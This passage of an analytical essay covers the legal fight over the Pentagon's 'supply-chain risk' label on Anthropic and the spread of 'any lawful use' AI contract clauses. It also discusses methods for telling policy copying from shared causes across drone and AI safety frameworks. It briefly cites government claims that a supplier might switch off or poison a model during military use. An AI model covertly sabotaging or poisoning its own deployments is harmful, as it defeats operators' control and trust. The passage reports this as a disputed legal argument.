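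The government's account of the danger had also changed. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so the government argued instead that the company might poison a later version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version before using it. She was also unimpressed that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, while calling the company a threat.

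The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April all three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September they upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account from a small legal news site that quotes the opinion at length. The test, the majority wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever.

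Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage", she read it as meaning deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI would be at greater risk than she suggested, because it controls live filters on the Pentagon's use of its models and so has more power to deny a function than Anthropic ever had.

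The rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum was about that term, which supports the majority. But Michael's memo, which the Pentagon relied on in both cases, also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

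Together, the rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including the parts that contractors run. Lin's ruling lifted the wider penalties, so contractors may use Claude in their other business, and civilian agencies may buy it. She did not require the Pentagon to use Anthropic, and both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured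 the executive.

### Who should decide what the military does with a model

Michael mainly argues that a private company should not write the rules of the American armed forces. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* likewise argues that those rules should be set by officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a danger even if it means no harm. Soldiers who have trained with a model cannot easily replace it during a crisis. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic offered exceptions to its limits, but only if the Pentagon telephoned for permission in real time. If that is accurate, the Pentagon has a good reason not to depend on the company in a war.

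Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that it knew how its models fail and that they could not yet be trusted to choose whom to kill. Aircraft manufacturers likewise tell air forces what their aircraft cannot safely do. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the company's limits were unacceptable.

The argument from reliability is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. If testing showed that a model had become reliable enough to direct a weapon, Anthropic's objection would no longer apply. On surveillance, Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. But its main complaint was that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so surveillance could be legal and still wrong. That is a political judgment, so the objection that nobody elected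 Anthropic is strongest here.

However, a clause that allows any lawful use mostly leaves the decision to the government's own lawyers, who often work in secret, rather than to voters or Congress. For example, the public read the Obama administration's white paper on imminence only after someone leaked it. Tech Policy Press argues that the government sought the clause because it considers some mass surveillance of Americans legal. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to both sides' arrangements. She told The Intercept that companies should not make decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility, whether they are recommending targets or setting limits.

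Neither principle required a blacklisting. The Pentagon could have declined to renew Anthropic's contract, and Anthropic could have kept its limits and lost the business. Most of the outside briefs filed in Washington supported Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists former military leaders, 149 former judges and technology trade groups among its supporters. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported it in a personal capacity, and OpenAI itself told the government it opposed the designation. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only brief for the government.

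### Where the clause has spread

The terms are spreading from the Pentagon to other parts of the American government. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a clause giving the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful government purpose", as quoted by the advocacy site Cloud Publica. The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. It takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley. Its effect on a supplier's ban on particular uses depends on how broad a licence the final text grants. The Pentagon is also spreading other policies through its purchases. In October it gave its buyers guidance on Trump's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

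There is no public evidence that another government has adopted the clause, although military contracts are often secret. Few other governments could impose it in the same way. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, largely because military contractors would have had to drop it too. A government with a smaller defence industry could not threaten a loss that large. European governments may not need such a threat, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Constantin points out that a European company refusing a military use could rely only on its contract.

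A new AI company hoping to sell to the Pentagon would probably conclude that it must accept "any lawful use" and can add only limits that restate existing law. It might also keep its doubts private. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, while the appeals court thought it was for refusing a term, and a company that signed without objecting publicly would avoid both grounds for punishment. If the September ruling stands, the company may also hesitate to keep technical control over its models, since the majority treated such control as part of the danger.

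But refusing has had some rewards. In the days after OpenAI announced its agreement, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos anyway. A company with millions of ordinary customers, or with a model the government badly wants, can refuse more easily than a start-up whose main customer is the military.

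## How to tell copying from a shared cause, and where drones mislead about AI

Seven companies accepted the Pentagon's wording within four months of Hegseth's order, plainly because of it. Most other similarities between early and later users of drones and AI are harder to explain. Later users may act like early ones because they face the same threats, prices and temptations, and they might have done the same even if nobody had gone first.

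Good evidence supports this objection for drones. *Droning On* found that states with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and suggests that democracies and autocracies had different reasons for wanting them. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) describes two schools of thought. One expected other states to follow the American example and carry out more strikes of their own. The other held that drones do not change how leaders decide to use force. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, wrote that calling the campaign against al-Qaeda a "drone program" was a little like calling the First World War a "machine gun program".

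Horowitz and his co-authors concluded that the effects of drones depend on the setting, and that analysts had paid too little attention to repression at home. An autocrat who fears that soldiers will refuse to fire on fellow citizens can rely on a few loyal drone operators instead. He would have this reason to buy drones even if the United States had never used them to kill anyone in Yemen.

AI companies share pressures too. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. If they reached that view because their companies face the same competition, a retreat by one company does not explain a retreat by the other.

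Whether later entrants copy or respond to a shared cause affects what a first mover can achieve. If they copy, more restraint by the United States or Anthropic would have produced more restraint elsewhere. If they respond to a shared cause, that restraint would mainly have changed the first mover's own conduct.

### Why statistics struggle to settle it

Social scientists call part of the difficulty Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. *Transnational diffusion* recounts that in 1889 Galton commented on a paper comparing marriage laws across many societies. He pointed out that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". A researcher who treated each tribe as a separate case would then be counting the same evidence several times.

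A standard formula for estimating an average counts n cases as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two of them. The 12 companies' safety frameworks would count as about two independent cases if their correlation were 0.5. The 48 states that operated armed drones in 2025 would count as about eight even if their correlation were only 0.1. These correlations are invented, but the real ones are unlikely to be zero, since nearly half of those states bought their first armed drones from Turkey and most of the companies faced the same government deadline. Targeted killing is even harder to study, because few states openly claim the right to do it and nobody can count the secret cases.

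*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows why more data of the same kind would not be enough to tell copying from a shared cause. Its example is two friends, Joey and Ian, who jump off a bridge. Joey jumps first and may have inspired Ian. But perhaps they became friends because both like danger, or perhaps the bridge is collapsing. If a liking for danger brought them together, Joey's jump makes it more likely that Ian likes danger and will jump too, even if Joey has no influence on him.

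Britain and the United States are close allies partly because they see threats in similar ways, so an American strike would help to predict a British one even if Britain were not copying. For rival AI companies, the shared cause is more likely to be their surroundings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, in which people with ties to one another also share surroundings that affect them all. Leading developers buy similar chips, compete for the same customers and answer to many of the same regulators.

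Knowing who appears to follow whom does not distinguish copying from a shared cause either. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and a person could still appear to follow a friend more than the friend followed them. Data showing that rivals follow Anthropic more than Anthropic follows them would therefore not, by itself, show copying. A researcher would have to measure the hidden trait, such as a government's fear of terrorism, or prevent one party from acting and see whether the other still acts.

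Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) similarly showed, in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, that governments learning only from their own experience could have produced much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion. Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, looked for better evidence by simulating a grid of 49 states that repeatedly chose between two policies, one of which worked better. In one version the states learned from their own results, and in the other they gave more weight to their neighbours' results. Adam concluded that clusters of similar policies can lead researchers to see diffusion where there is none, and that repeated policy reversals under a stable government are a better sign that states are learning from one another.

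### Five signs of copying

Researchers can better distinguish copying from a shared cause by studying single cases closely for evidence that a shared cause would rarely produce. Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely at first, and an error in the original text appears in one in ten copied texts but only one in a thousand independent ones. Finding that error in a later text makes copying 100 times as likely as a shared cause.

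Acting later is almost no evidence of copying by itself, because every later entrant does so. A quick response is somewhat better evidence, as when Baidu reversed its position on open weights within a month of DeepSeek's release. But a quick follower may already have been preparing, as OpenAI was with o3-mini, or both sides may have reacted to the same event.

Reused wording is better evidence. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared the texts of several hundred trade agreements. The abstract of a later version, reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2019), reports that at least 100 agreements took 80 per cent or more of their content from an earlier one. Negotiators may copy simply to save time. A third party may also have supplied the words, as METR does with its example frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, notes that one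 passage in Anthropic's compliance framework follows California's statute almost word for word, so another company whose text matched Anthropic's might only be copying the law.

A single shared word is very weak evidence of copying. Meta's Frontier AI Framework had become the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" by October 2026, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has "scaling" in its title, but the whole industry uses that word for making models larger.

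A later entrant may cite the first mover openly, though sometimes only as an excuse. In 2009 Barack Obama delayed a meeting with the Dalai Lama until after a trip to China. The Dalai Lama's envoy, Lodi Gyari, later said that some other governments had used the delay as an excuse to avoid irritating China. They probably wanted to avoid meeting him anyway, but the American example made that easier. An imitator may also not acknowledge its source. China condemned American rules for years, then imitated them in its rare-earth rules without saying so. A first mover may also overstate its influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. The dates fit, but this is Anthropic's own account.

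The most telling sign of copying is a feature that serves no local need. A 2008 trade agreement between Canada and Peru contains a "Schedule of Colombia", apparently because Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time. When Venezuela copied Mexico's law on tax havens, it kept a reference to the wishes of the Mexican legislature, as well as Mexico's blacklist, which included Venezuela. No shared threat would produce these mistakes. Among the drone cases, the closest match is the gust speed of 46.3 kilometres per hour in China's export controls. Such leftovers show where a drafter found the text, but not why the government wanted the policy. Venezuela may have decided to have a blacklist before it looked for a model.

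Shared gaps can also be evidence of copying. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an Oxford comparison of AI safety frameworks, which found that they increasingly share a general structure but mostly ignore the wider literature on managing risk. If the companies had started independently, more of them would probably have used that literature, so the gap suggests that they looked mainly at one another. However, staff with similar training could also have overlooked the same literature.

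A later entrant that copies should also change when the first mover changes. Checking for this is the closest we can get to holding the first mover back and watching what the others do, but a new shared pressure can move both at once. Zhu compared successive versions of company frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Much of this happened before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. By Zhu's counts, the share for the other companies fell from 75 per cent in revisions before 2026 to 60 per cent in revisions during 2026. It should have risen if they were following Anthropic. This evidence is rough because some of the 2026 revisions may have preceded Anthropic's, and Zhu was the only human to code the changes, with language models assisting and checking.

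Google DeepMind comes closer to the reversals that Adam recommends looking for, because it added a sentence about rivals' conduct and removed it seven months later. But Anthropic had kept its own exception, so Google DeepMind was not following Anthropic when it removed the sentence. An imitator may also be unable to change back. California's law, for example, still requires frameworks regardless of what Anthropic does with its own.

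In the table, "absent" means that the record does not show the sign. The name in brackets is the supposed first mover.

| Case | Comes after | Reuses wording | Cites the first mover | Keeps useless features | Changes with the first mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone purchases (United States) | Weak: buying rose once China began selling | Absent: purchases leave no text to compare | Absent: officers in Nigeria named price and availability | Absent: many buyers chose cheaper aircraft that suited them | Absent: buying grew through every shift in US policy |
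| Wider idea of imminence (United States) | Weak: Britain came later, but Israel came earlier | Weak: allies share criteria that they developed together | Weak: politicians abroad cited US strikes more than US law | Absent: each state fitted it to its own enemies | Absent: Britain stayed broad after a partial US retreat in 2016 |
| MTCR restraint (United States) | Weak: China pledged to follow the guidelines but sold large drones | Weak: members agreed a common text | Weak: China and Israel refer to the guidelines, not to US refusals | Absent: China's odd gust speed comes from another regime | Absent: no member clearly followed the 2020 change |
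| Safety frameworks (Anthropic) | Weak: most companies waited for a government deadline | Strong: several weapons thresholds nearly match | Weak: Anthropic makes the main claim itself | Weak: Naver has the same three-month testing cycle | Weak: rivals added similar exceptions but did not follow the dropped pause |
| Open-weight releases (DeepSeek) | Strong: Baidu changed course in 25 days | Absent: releases leave little distinctive text | Strong: the heads of Baidu and OpenAI credited DeepSeek | Absent: OpenAI kept its best models closed | Absent: Baidu closed ERNIE 5.0 without a similar move by DeepSeek |
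| "Any lawful use" clause (Pentagon) | Strong: seven suppliers accepted within four months | Strong: contracts and a civilian draft use close variants | Weak: suppliers met a demand and did not follow an example | Absent: broad rights suit any government buyer | Absent: the Pentagon has kept its terms |

The evidence of influence is strongest for open-weight releases and the Pentagon's clause. DeepSeek influenced rivals by example, but the Pentagon used its power as a customer, so the clause is weak evidence that anyone found its terms persuasive. The evidence is next strongest for safety frameworks, though shared advisers and the Seoul deadline explain some of the resemblance. The shared-cause objection is strongest for drone purchases, which show no strong sign of copying. This assessment may understate American influence, because a defence ministry could have bought drones after watching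 American strikes and left no public record of its reasons.

### Differences that change the lesson

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so the history of drones can lead us to overestimate how long refusing to share a capability keeps it from others, and to underestimate how much can follow from a single decision to publish. Weights also carry some of their developer's choices, because a downloaded model refuses whatever it was trained to refuse until somebody trains that away. A Reaper drone comes with no rule about whom to kill. An open-weight developer's defaults could therefore be copied more exactly than American drone doctrine was.

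The lag between leaders and followers is also shorter in AI, at about three months compared with about a decade for drones. Companies that close together are usually already building the same thing, so they are more likely to have decided independently, and the shared-cause objection is stronger than it was for drones. The short lag does help researchers, because ten years of three-month rounds would give them 40 chances to see whether rivals follow.

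Companies set much of the practice in AI. They are fewer and more alike than states, and governments can give them orders, so a practice can spread among them quickly, but it also has less authority because a legislature can overrule it. Strict rules may spread further in AI than the drone case suggests. *Transnational diffusion* describes a "California effect", named after the state's limits on car emissions. Manufacturers had to meet the limits to keep selling there, and once they had paid to redesign their cars, they had a reason to want the same rules elsewhere. No buyer of armed drones had such power over the United States or China, but California and the European Union may have it over AI companies. However, the same review cites research on trade and labour rights in which trading partners' standards affected a country's laws more than its actual practice.

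AI companies publish their policies, so anyone can compare the texts, but governments kept most of their rules for drone strikes secret. Copying will therefore look more common in AI even if it is equally common in both fields. The published AI policies are also an imperfect record. Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 64 per cent of material changes from the companies' own accounts of their revisions, and that companies had replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers of less capable models may simply face less outside pressure to publish detailed plans, so a thin framework does not always mean that a company rejected the leader's example.

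More than a billion people use AI, whereas the public never operated Predator drones. AI customers can reward or punish a company directly, as many ChatGPT users did when they uninstalled it after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. People also base their expectations on early products, so a new chatbot that refuses far more than familiar ones may struggle to find customers. Early choices are therefore probably harder to reverse in AI than they were for drones, especially permissive choices that users like. This reasoning applies much less to military AI or to models that a company uses only internally, because they have few users, who are often bound to secrecy.

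### Other precedents for AI

Scholars have chosen different precedents for different parts of AI. Bode and Huelss treat drones as a precedent for autonomous weapons, because in both cases routine use seems to have shifted what militaries find acceptable. In Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, Zachary Kallenborn looks to the treaties on land mines and chemical weapons. The mine treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. A similarly narrow treaty could cover machine-learning weapons aimed at people, which may mistake farmers for soldiers, while letting armies keep the weapons they most fear giving up. The chemical weapons treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their past use as weapons and their civilian uses. Kallenborn suggests similarly sorting autonomous weapons by their danger to civilians.

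These are good reasons to write a treaty in a certain form, but they do not show that one state's early restraint will lead others to restrain themselves. Both treaties also cover physical objects that inspectors can look for, whereas software can make an existing weapon autonomous without changing its appearance.

Researchers who study AI companies tend to draw comparisons from outside the military. Stelling and colleagues used aviation and nuclear power, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a review that also considered finance and biological laboratories. These industries have long experience assessing rare but severe failures, which is the main purpose of a safety framework. They are less useful for predicting whether rivals will imitate a careful company, because regulators imposed many of their safety practices.

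Zhu's closest precedent, at least for method, is a study of how more than a million website privacy policies changed over time. Companies write both privacy policies and safety frameworks about their own conduct, and can later rewrite them. Zhu found that companies' accounts did not identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu thinks this fits what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure but does something different inside.

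If that is right, a new AI company could copy the published framework without learning what the first mover actually did. With drones, the problem was nearly the opposite, because other governments could see many of the American strikes but for years had to guess at the rules behind them.
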